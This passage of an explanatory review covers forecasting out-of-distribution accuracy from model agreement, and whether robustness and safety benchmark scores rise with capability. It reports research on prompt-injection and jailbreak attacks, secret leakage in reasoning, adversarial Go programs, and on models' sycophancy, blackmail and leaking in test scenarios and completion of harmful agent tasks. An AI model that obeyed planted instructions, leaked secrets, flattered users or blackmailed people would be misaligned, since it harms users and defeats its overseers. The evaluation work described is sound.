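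For the trend to break, the shift has to change how some feature relates to the right answer, and the models have to differ in how much they rely on that feature. If models can reach the same ID accuracy with more or less reliance on the feature, their OOD results scatter, as they do under even noise on CIFAR-10 and apparently on Camelyon17. If relying more on the feature raises ID accuracy, models with higher ID accuracy do worse OOD, as on Colored MNIST with many wrong labels or in Teney's networks after too many passes through the data. A developer cannot tell from ID scores whether either of the two conditions for a break holds. But models that rely on different features will often give different answers to the same new input, and a developer can detect this without labels.

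## Can accuracy in a new setting be forecast without labeled data from it?

Fitting the accuracy line normally requires labeled data from the new setting, and the labels are often harder to get than the unlabeled examples. A hospital may be able to export thousands of new tissue slides quickly, but a pathologist has to examine each one before the hospital can measure a classifier's accuracy on them.

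Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that unlabeled data from a new setting are often enough to forecast accuracy there. Their method compares different models' answers with each other instead of with the correct answers.

### Fitting the line from agreements

The agreement of two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer. Baek and colleagues measured it for pairs of neural networks on more than 20 OOD benchmarks and plotted each pair's OOD agreement against its ID agreement on the probit scale. Where the models' ID and OOD accuracies lay close to a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. Where the accuracies were scattered, the agreements were too. They called this pattern "agreement on the line".

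The simpler of their two forecasting methods, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Collect several neural networks trained on the same ID data, and measure each one's accuracy on a labeled ID test set.
2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on the ID test set and on unlabeled OOD data.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line through the pairs.
4. Apply that line to each network's ID accuracy.

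Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of ID inputs and 79.5% of OOD inputs, and another pair agrees on 80% and 68.2%. On the probit scale these points are (1.28, 0.82) and (0.84, 0.47), and the line through them has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2. Applying this line to a model with 92% ID accuracy, or 1.405 on the probit scale, gives 0.8 × 1.405 − 0.2 = 0.924, a forecast of about 82% OOD accuracy.

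ALine-S uses OOD agreements only to find the line, so two models with equal ID accuracy always get the same forecast. ALine-D also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the OOD data. It assumes that a pair's distance from the agreement line equals the average distance of its two members from the accuracy line. Each pair then gives one equation, and three models are enough to solve for every model's distance. If every pair that includes the 92% model lies 0.1 below the agreement line, and all other pairs lie on it, that model must be 0.2 below the accuracy line. Its forecast drops from 82% to about 76.5%.

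It is not obvious why agreement between models should predict their accuracy in a new setting. Earlier research found that two copies of a network trained with different random seeds agree on in-distribution data about as often as each is right, provided their confidence is well calibrated. This does not fully explain agreement on the line, which also holds for pairs with different designs and pairs of snapshots from one training run, whose agreement does not equal their accuracy. Most other kinds of model lack the property. For random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers, the line through the agreements has a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line.

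*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) supports part of the finding mathematically. In its simplified setting, the lines for error and disagreement have the same slope under certain conditions, but their intercepts can differ, and a different intercept shifts the forecast. In the example above, an intercept of −0.3 instead of −0.2 would lower the forecast from 82.2% to 79.5%.

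### How accurate the forecasts were

The strongest competing method in the 2022 comparison was average thresholded confidence (ATC). It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID examples above it matches the model's ID accuracy. The share of OOD examples above the same threshold is then the forecast of OOD accuracy. The errors below are in percentage points, averaged over the models.

| OOD test data | Slope of accuracy line | Slope of agreement line | R² of agreement line | Error, ALine-D | Error, ATC |
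|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

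ATC did nearly as well as ALine-D on the first five shifts and better on ImageNet-V2. ATC was weaker for models with low accuracy, while ALine-D worked about as well for them as for good ones. ALine-D's advantage was largest on Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs, where neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line, and Baek and colleagues do not know why. However, averaging each model's stated confidence gave an error of 4.46 points on the wildlife photographs, which was smaller than ALine-D's.

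The CIFAR-10.2 row is the worrying one because its agreements fit a line almost perfectly, but the line is too steep. For a model with 92% ID accuracy, the accuracy line predicts 78.6% OOD accuracy and the agreement line predicts 83.0%. A developer without labels would have only the 83.0% estimate.

Baek and colleagues also applied ALine-D to snapshots from a single training run, so a developer doesn't need a large collection of networks. The average errors were 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

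### Models that share a starting point

The networks in the 2022 experiments mostly learned their task over tens or hundreds of passes through the data. Foundation models are large models that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to a task with a little extra training, called fine-tuning. Lightly fine-tuned copies of one foundation model may revert to the same pretrained behavior on unfamiliar data. They would then agree too often, so a forecast based on their agreement would be too high.

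*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of making the copies differ: shuffling the order of the training examples, giving each copy a different 10% of them, and starting each copy's last layer (the part that turns internal features into an answer) from different random values. Only the random last layers reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the agreements still fell on a clear line, but it ran close to the diagonal, as if the shift did little harm.

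Errors here are percentages of the true score, so a 10% error on a true accuracy of 60% is six percentage points. On pictures with artificial corruptions, the average error was 14.6% with random last layers, 37.0% with shuffled data and 35.9% with different subsets. On a question-answering test drawn from Amazon reviews, the errors were 6.3%, 10.3% and 16.2%, in the same order.

Copies of different foundation models can be combined as well. Eleven fine-tuned language models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama families shared one accuracy line despite their different training data. ALine-D's error on the text tasks ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%. It was less accurate on images, with errors from 2% on CIFAR-10.1 to 18% on drawings and photographs of household objects, and ATC was again better on ImageNet-V2. These figures leave out every shift on which the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or lower,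 including Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs. A developer could apply the same filter without labels, but would then have no forecast for the excluded shifts.

The extension has limits that matter for current language models. The method did not forecast accuracy reliably when the team used different pretrained models without fine-tuning them for the task, which is how people normally use chat models. The largest models in the study had about seven billion parameters, and the tasks had answers that are easy to compare, such as a category or a short span of text.

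### Ten methods on 29 data sets

Researchers tend to test each new forecasting method differently, which makes published results hard to compare. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 OOD data sets with 1,444 trained models. For each data set, they measured the rank correlation between the forecasts and the true accuracies, which is 1 if the forecasts rank the models in exactly the right order and −1 if they reverse it. They call a method effective on a data set if this correlation exceeds 0.7.

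By that standard, agreement on the line was effective on 20 of the 29 data sets and ATC on 19. COTT, which compares the mix of labels a model predicts on OOD data with the mix of true labels in the ID data, was effective on 18. Neighborhood invariance, which checks whether a model's answer stays the same when the input is slightly altered, was effective on 15 of the 27 image data sets. The other methods did worse.

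| OOD test data | Agreement on the line | ATC | COTT | Neighborhood invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Objects against new backgrounds | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
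| Camelyon17 | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.51 |
| Waterbirds, land background | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.88 | −0.19 |
| Celebrity faces, blond men | 0.16 | 0.39 | −0.83 | 0.03 |
| Chest X-rays, ill women | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.79 |

Earlier studies had mostly tested their methods on artificial corruptions, which are among the easiest shifts. In the last three rows, the test set is a subgroup that contradicts a shortcut in the training data. In the collection of celebrity faces, for example, most blond people are women, and models learn to treat men as not blond. They then misclassify blond men with high confidence, so methods that rely on confidence fail. COTT fails because every person in the test set is blond. A model that labels them all correctly predicts a mix of labels very unlike the training mix, and COTT counts that mismatch as error.

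To test whether shortcuts were the cause, Yu and colleagues applied five of the methods to subgroups without a strong shortcut, namely the separate categories in a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so small or unusual test groups do not by themselves make the methods fail. However, the comparison uses a different data set and does not completely isolate the effect of the shortcut.

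The benchmark measures only how well a method ranks models, so a method could score 1.0 while overestimating every model's accuracy by ten points. ALine-S applies the same rising line to every model, so it ranks them in the same order as ID accuracy does and cannot score higher.

Choosing a method after seeing the results would overstate how well accuracy can be forecast. One of the weaker methods overall measures how far apart a model's internal features place the different classes. Its correlation was 0.78 on the chest X-rays and 0.75 on Camelyon17, where agreement on the line had a negative correlation. On a collection of online comments, its correlation was −0.85, while agreement on the line had a correlation of 0.82. A developer without labels has no way to know which of the two to use.

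### What a straight agreement line leaves open

Baek and colleagues say that no method succeeds on every shift, but that theirs has the advantage that a developer can check whether to use it. If the agreements don't fall on a line, the accuracies probably don't either, and the forecast should not be trusted. This check flags the failures on Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs, where the R² of the agreement line was only 0.23 and 0.42.

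But the check can only show that the agreements are linear. The forecast also requires the agreement line and the accuracy line to coincide, and testing that takes labels. The copies of a foundation model that differed only in the order of their training data had linear agreements but poor forecasts. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of the CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.2.

When models share a shortcut, the line relating ID to OOD agreement can differ from the line relating ID to OOD accuracy. Suppose several models sort inputs into two classes and all follow the same shortcut on the same half of the inputs. The shortcut is right 90% of the time in ID data and 10% after the shift. On the other half, each model uses a sound feature, is right with probability p both before and after the shift, and makes errors independently of the others. A model with p = 75% has an ID accuracy of 82.5%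 and an OOD accuracy of 42.5%. Two such models always agree on the first half of the inputs and agree on 62.5% of the second half, so their total agreement is 81.25% both before and after the shift.

The same happens for any other values of p. Every pair lies exactly on the diagonal, R² is 1, and the method forecasts no loss of accuracy. The models' accuracies also lie on a straight line when plotted as raw percentages, but that line is 40 points below the diagonal.

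Trained models show a milder version of this problem. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several data sets in which 90% of the examples came from a majority group, then tested them on an even mix of majority and minority. Without shortcuts in the training data, agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly. With shortcuts, accuracy followed one curve and agreement followed a higher one, so forecasts from agreement were systematically too high. Liang and colleagues think the models had learned the same shortcuts to different degrees and therefore made the same mistakes. Because agreement was curved, a careful check for linearity might have revealed the problem, which it would not do in the two-class example above.

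Errors that models share harm the forecast when the shift creates them, but not when they are equally common before and after it, because the method only needs the relation between agreement and accuracy to stay the same. This also explains why subgroup shifts are so difficult for other label-free methods. If the inputs look familiar and only their relation to the right answer has changed, the unlabeled data contain no trace of the change. These methods did well on objects against new backgrounds, and Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the pictures changed a lot while their relation to the labels changed little. With language models, the relevant change may not be in the text at all. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) concerns shifts in variables that a model cannot observe, which can compromise evaluation.

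### Language models that make the same mistakes

Agreement between language models is easy to measure, because anyone can ask several of them the same question. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had three models infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the models' agreement and their accuracy. It recommends measuring agreement on an unlabeled sample as an early sign of whether a task is feasible. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it covers only eight settings. The correlation is also across tasks, not across models on one task.

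An answer that many models share is probably right if the models tend to make different mistakes, but agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

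*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a simple mathematical account of how agreement among models can mislead. It assumes that a model that gets a question wrong gives one particular attractive answer with probability s, and some other wrong answer otherwise. The probability that all the models give the same wrong answer is the "shared-error floor", which no measure of agreement can detect. If three models each have a 20% chance of getting a hard question right and s is 0.8, all three give the attractive wrong answer with probability (0.8 × 0.8)³, or about 26%, and the right answer with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. The paper also describes a favorable case, in which agreement among models with less correlated errors can identify correct answers better than a model trained to grade reasoning.

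Adding models or using different providers may not help much. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different small models' errors on estimation questions were so strongly correlated that 30 answers carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), language models judged other models' outputs, and judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

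Researchers have looked for signals that depend less on agreement among similar models. For example, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines a specialized classifier's predictions with those of a foundation model, which is unlikely to have learned shortcuts specific to the classifier's training data. This helps only if the foundation model does not make the same errors as the classifier.

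A model's consistency with itself can also be used to forecast its accuracy. *Operadic consistency* (2026) uses a consistency score on questions that take several steps of reasoning, and forecasts a new model's accuracy on a data set to within 3.0 percentage points on average. It needs no labels for the new model, but it is fitted to eleven earlier models whose accuracy on the same data set is known, so someone must already have labeled the data. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) uses labels from other benchmarks instead. It learns to predict correct answers from how uncertain a model is as it writes, then estimates accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks it has not seen.

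*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compares a range of label-free uncertainty measures on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. On long-form output, all of them were close to chance at telling good answers from bad ones.

Given these weaknesses, a small labeled sample is often more useful than a better label-free method. If a model's true OOD accuracy is 80%, scoring it on 400 randomly chosen examples gives an estimate with a standard error of two percentage points, which is comparable to ALine-D's error on the shifts where it works well. In the two-class example, the same 400 labels would reveal the shared shortcut, because the model would score around 42% instead of the forecast 82%. A small sample is less useful for detecting rare failures. If a model does something harmful on one input in 10,000, a sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing no example of it.

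## Does robustness come automatically as models become more capable?

A developer who cannot predict a model's score in a new setting may still expect the next, more capable model to do better there without special effort. That expectation combines three claims: that OOD accuracy rises with capability, that the gap between ID and OOD accuracy closes, and that models become harder to fool on purpose. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, classifiers on the slope-0.7 line become more accurate OOD as they become more accurate ID, but the ratio of their OOD error to their ID error grows, and the line does not measure how well they resist deliberate attacks.

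### What pretraining does for accuracy and for the gap

Much of large models' capability comes from pretraining on broad data. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, satellite images and wildlife photographs. On all three tasks, these networks had higher ID and OOD accuracy than networks trained from scratch, which supports the claim that OOD accuracy rises with capability.

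The results for the gap are weaker. Only the wildlife classifiers deviated from the usual line relating ID to OOD accuracy, and their position also depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small. On the other two tasks, the pretrained networks' OOD accuracy matched what their ID accuracy predicted.

Fine-tuning on ID data may itself raise a model's accuracy on that data more than on other data. Miller's team tested this by applying ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 zero-shot, meaning without training them on CIFAR-10 data, which is possible because ImageNet includes CIFAR-10's ten classes. If training on ID data caused the whole drop in accuracy, these models should be equally accurate on the original test pictures and the re-collected ones, and so lie on the diagonal. They fell on a line below the diagonal, though closer to it than the usual line. The team concludes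 that part of the drop comes from training on ID data and part from the new pictures being harder for current methods. People do about equally well on both sets.

The team also tested two versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text. When used zero-shot, they were slightly above the usual CIFAR-10 line but below the line of the zero-shot ImageNet models. CLIP was trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, so more pretraining data did not increase effective robustness here, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

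Adapting a pretrained model to a task tends to reduce its effective robustness. When Miller's team trained only a new last layer on top of CLIP, the model was generally closer to the ordinary line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy than zero-shot CLIP was. Miller and colleagues also report that another group tracked models through fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that they lost effective robustness as they gained accuracy.

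Suppose, as an invented example, that a zero-shot model has 80% ID accuracy and 77% OOD accuracy. The slope-0.7 line predicts 72.2% OOD accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is +4.8 points. After fine-tuning, the model scores 95% ID and 88% OOD. The line now predicts 87.5%, so effective robustness falls to +0.5 points. Fine-tuning raised OOD accuracy by 11 points, so a developer who wants the most correct answers in the new setting is still better off fine-tuning. But it also widened the gap between ID and OOD accuracy from three points to seven, which makes ID accuracy a worse estimate of accuracy in the new setting.

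### Does size protect against an attacker?

The theorem behind the line doesn't apply to attacks, because it excludes inputs chosen to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined 63 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. Their ordinary ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 97.9% with their accuracy on unusually hard natural photographs, where 100% would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on pictures with small alterations computed to cause errors was −41.8%, so the more accurate classifiers were, if anything, worse under attack.

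*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of how size affects language models' robustness. It tested Pythia, a family of research models trained on the same public data, in sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, a more modern family, from 0.5 to 14 billion. The models were fine-tuned as classifiers on tasks such as recognizing spam, judging whether a movie review is positive and choosing the less harmful of two replies. The study then ran automated attacks only on inputs that each model had classified correctly, so that a lack of ability would not count as a lack of robustness.

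Without defensive training, larger models were sometimes more robust. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compares the lengths of two words, and the Qwen2.5 results were also mixed. Accuracy before the attack did little to predict robustness, since every Pythia model had scored at least 98% on spam.

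The team then applied adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, add the successful attacks to its training data with the right answers, and repeat. Attack success on several tasks dropped from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. Larger models that started out more robust than smaller ones kept their lead but did not widen it.

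Size helped more when the attack differed from the one used in training. Against a slightly changed attack, large models kept most of their robustness gains, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attack changed more, no model's robustness transferred reliably. Larger models therefore generalize further from the attacks they have seen, but a developer doesn't know in advance whether the next attack will be similar enough for that robustness to transfer.

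Attackers can also use more computation. Howe and colleagues measured how much an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate on the spam task as the defender does more adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could keep that success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker therefore gains an advantage if both sides double their computation. This advantage was smaller for larger models, and the team suggests that defenders of sufficiently large models could eventually have the advantage instead. That is an extrapolation from one defense and a few attacks on models that are small by commercial standards.

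### Does thinking longer help?

Since late 2024, developers have also made models more capable by giving them more computation when they answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before a final response, and a developer can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether this extra reasoning helps o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks and did not tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

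More reasoning lowered attack success across many settings, in many cases toward zero. The improvement was largely on tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as an arithmetic problem in which the model should ignore any text between markers. More reasoning did not reliably lower attack success on requests for help with misuse, where an attacker could often find a wording that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules. Even human graders often disagreed about these answers. Since the same extra reasoning improves ordinary performance, these results would be the best evidence so far that robustness is a by-product of capability if they also held for ambiguous rules.

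Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely under attack: it can tell instructions apart from data, there are rules about what is allowed, it knows those rules, and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the last requirement. If a rule is vague or the model never learned it, reasoning longer still leaves the model without a clear rule to apply.

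*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With the longest budget, QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in a document about 75% of the time, up from 35%. It kept a secret contained in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed around 70%.

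All of this assumes that the attacker sees only the final answer. When the researchers instead checked whether unsafe text appeared anywhere in the reasoning, longer reasoning made every result worse. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the score on planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with a simple probability. If each token has at least a chance p of being unsafe, whatever came before it, a chain of L tokens contains an unsafe one with probability at least

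1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The researchers were counting a different output from the models' final answers, so the decline doesn't mean that those answers became less safe. Wu and colleagues add that the practical danger depends on what the attacker wants. A secret has leaked if it appears in visible reasoning, but a planted instruction may do no harm if the model discusses it and then ignores it.

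Extra reasoning may also help already robust models more than others, and the experiments in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) fit this pattern. The paper's hypothesis is that reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If this is right, developers can't replace defensive training with longer reasoning.

### Superhuman Go programs that still lose

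Go is a useful check on whether these weaknesses arise only because models are not good enough yet, since Go programs have long been better than any human. KataGo is one of the strongest. After researchers trained a program that could beat it, KataGo's developers began starting some of its training games from handwritten positions based on that program's strategy.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new adversaries, programs trained only to defeat KataGo. One of them won 91% of its games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 by exploiting a different weakness from the one the defensive training had targeted. A human expert could reproduce the attacks.

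Only 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from the defensive positions at first, and a few tenths of a percent did later, so heavier training on them might work better. The new adversary was also less effective when KataGo searched longer before each move, and less effective than older attacks. Longer search resembles longer reasoning in language models, and both seem to help without removing the vulnerability. The result still shows that a system with superhuman average performance can have weaknesses that a person could exploit.

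### How *Safetywashing* separates safety from capability

Resistance to attacks is only one part of safety. Developers also report scores for truthfulness, fairness, obedience and other properties. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues asked how many of these scores rise simply because models become more capable. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They first built a capability score from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and common sense:

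1. Put the results in a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because of its units.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most.
4. Multiply each model's rescaled results by those weights and add them up.

For the 26 chat models, this capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. The team then oriented each safety benchmark so that a higher score means safer, and computed its rank correlation with the capability score. If a safety benchmark ranked five models in the same order as capability, except that the top two swapped places and the bottom two swapped places, the correlation would be 80%.

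For comparison, the SAT and ACT mathematics tests, which are meant to measure nearly the same thing, correlate at 81.5%, and the 12 capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. They also report the correlation with training compute. Where the developer has not published the compute, they estimate it as 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

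| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good replies over several turns, as a model judges them | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
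| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fill gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests under attack | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
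| WMDP, three areas | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

The table includes MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena because many researchers use them to measure alignment, meaning how well a model satisfies human preferences. People prefer competent assistants, so a more knowledgeable model wins more votes whether or not it is safer. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability in this way.

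The bottom entries need more careful interpretation. WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse, so its correlation almost follows from its design. Scores on MACHIAVELLI differed little between models, so the downward trend is real but shallow. For jailbreaks, "did not rise" is a safer description than "fell". With 26 models, a rank correlation must exceed roughly 39% in magnitude before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only one of the three jailbreak sets exceeds that, barely. Sycophancy is the clearest case of behavior that got worse as models became more capable.

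Ren and colleagues suggest the difference may be that ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize a wrong, which is a capability, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities, or how a model tends to act. They warn against relying on this distinction without measurement, because intuitive arguments were a poor guide to the correlations throughout their study.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Two common measures of it, the Brier score and the root mean squared calibration error, had correlations with accuracy of 95.5% and 20.1%. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term, the average of P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the model is right at a given level of confidence. If one model is always 60% confident and right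 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one. A developer who reported the Brier score would therefore seem to have improved calibration just by making the model more accurate.

A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. Ren and colleagues infer that truthfulness, as TruthfulQA measures it, will probably improve as models grow, and that researchers should therefore work on problems that growth doesn't solve. This trend is the closest counterpart in safety research to accuracy on the line, and it has the same weakness, because it describes only the models that developers happened to build.

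### Capability, or the effort that came with it?

Developers of more capable models have usually also put more work into making them safe, so a correlation between capability and safety across released models mixes the effect of capability with the effect of that work. Suppose that with safety effort held constant, the refusal rate on harmful requests would fall by three percentage points each generation, because newer models are better at following instructions of any kind, and that the extra safety effort in each generation adds five points. The refusal rate then rises by two points per generation and correlates perfectly with capability. If a developer concluded that safety comes automatically and stopped adding effort, the rate would fall by three points per generation.

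The mixture can also hide harm in the other direction. If companies train models on user approval, sycophancy may come from that training rather than from capability.

Base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet been trained as assistants, offer a partial check. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 of them. The correlation with capability was 69.7% for TruthfulQA, 64.2% for MT-Bench and −65.6% for sycophancy, so the first two rise with capability and the third falls even without safety training. This check is much harder to run on refusals because base models have not learned to refuse.

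Safety effort is also most likely to matter for refusals. Howe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 chat models got better at resisting attacks on their refusals with every increase in size, although size did not consistently protect classifiers without safety training. They attribute the steady improvement to safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently. If so, scale made safety training more effective but could not replace it.

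Comparing models from the same developer holds some of the effort constant. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 41 models from 12 organizations, with capability measured as the average of two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. It measures safety by how often a model avoids blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, and by how well it refuses harmful requests under jailbreak attacks. Within developers, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for the scenarios and +0.26 for the jailbreaks. Among models of similar capability, safety scores differed clearly between organizations, which accounted for roughly a third of the variation in one measure and more than half in the other.

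This fits but doesn't prove the view that what developers do matters more than how capable their models are, because most organizations contributed only a few models, and tests of static knowledge may miss the skills a model needs to act on its own.

### Newer models and newer benchmarks

*Safetywashing* covers models from 2024 and earlier, and later work has broadly supported its mixed results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models similarly. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked models similarly, even across concepts such as knowledge and reasoning. Safety benchmarks often did not, and those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the relation to capability was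 strongly negative.

Accuracy on BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model. Its questions describe a situation without establishing, for example, who is stronger, and the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model may fail because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and the score correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

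Refusal rates, by contrast, did not simply follow capability for either harmful or harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a rise in refusals may reflect more caution without any improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Desai and colleagues obtained the same findings from the 27 models released before October 2024 as from the 26 released after it, so the pattern is not limited to early chat models. But they did not control for general ability, which may drive many scores at once. They also found that a benchmark's format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model, predicted correlations better than the concept it was meant to measure. Some of the apparent disagreement between safety benchmarks may therefore come from how they score answers.

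*PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, also found a near-zero correlation, about 0.10, between safety and general capability. It measured capability by LMArena rating, formerly called the Chatbot Arena rating, which others had treated as a measure of alignment.

Small samples make any one of these correlations uncertain, as Wang and colleagues found with their results. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, more capable ones did worse in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 added models and −0.16 across all 40. For jailbreaks, adding models moved the correlation from +0.08 to +0.34. In both cases, the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the underlying relationship had changed.

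Their results also let us compare successive models from one developer. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two safety scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer.

| Older model → newer model | GPQA | Not carrying out harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Ignoring planted instructions (InjecAgent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-4.1 | 53.6% → 66.3% | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.90 → 0.87 |
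| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-4.1-mini | 40.2% → 65.0% | 0.31 → 0.51 | 0.89 → 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-70B → Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% → 50.0% | 0.78 → 0.39 | 0.35 → 0.31 |

Capability rose in all three pairs. The two OpenAI models became less likely to complete harmful tasks, while the Llama model became much more likely to. Resistance to planted instructions fell slightly in all three, but each drop was small enough to occur by chance in a single run of 300 items.

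AgentHarm also complicates comparisons across capability levels because it measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails looks safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models compared, 0.89, and the second-lowest GPQA accuracy. A more capable successor that was equally willing to help with the same tasks would complete more of them and receive a lower safety score.

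## Why might alignment-relevant behavior resemble the shifts where the trend breaks?

Correlations between safety and capability scores describe groups of released models. They don't tell a developer whether one model's good conduct in familiar settings will carry over to new ones. One argument for expecting conduct to carry over less reliably than image accuracy has four premises:

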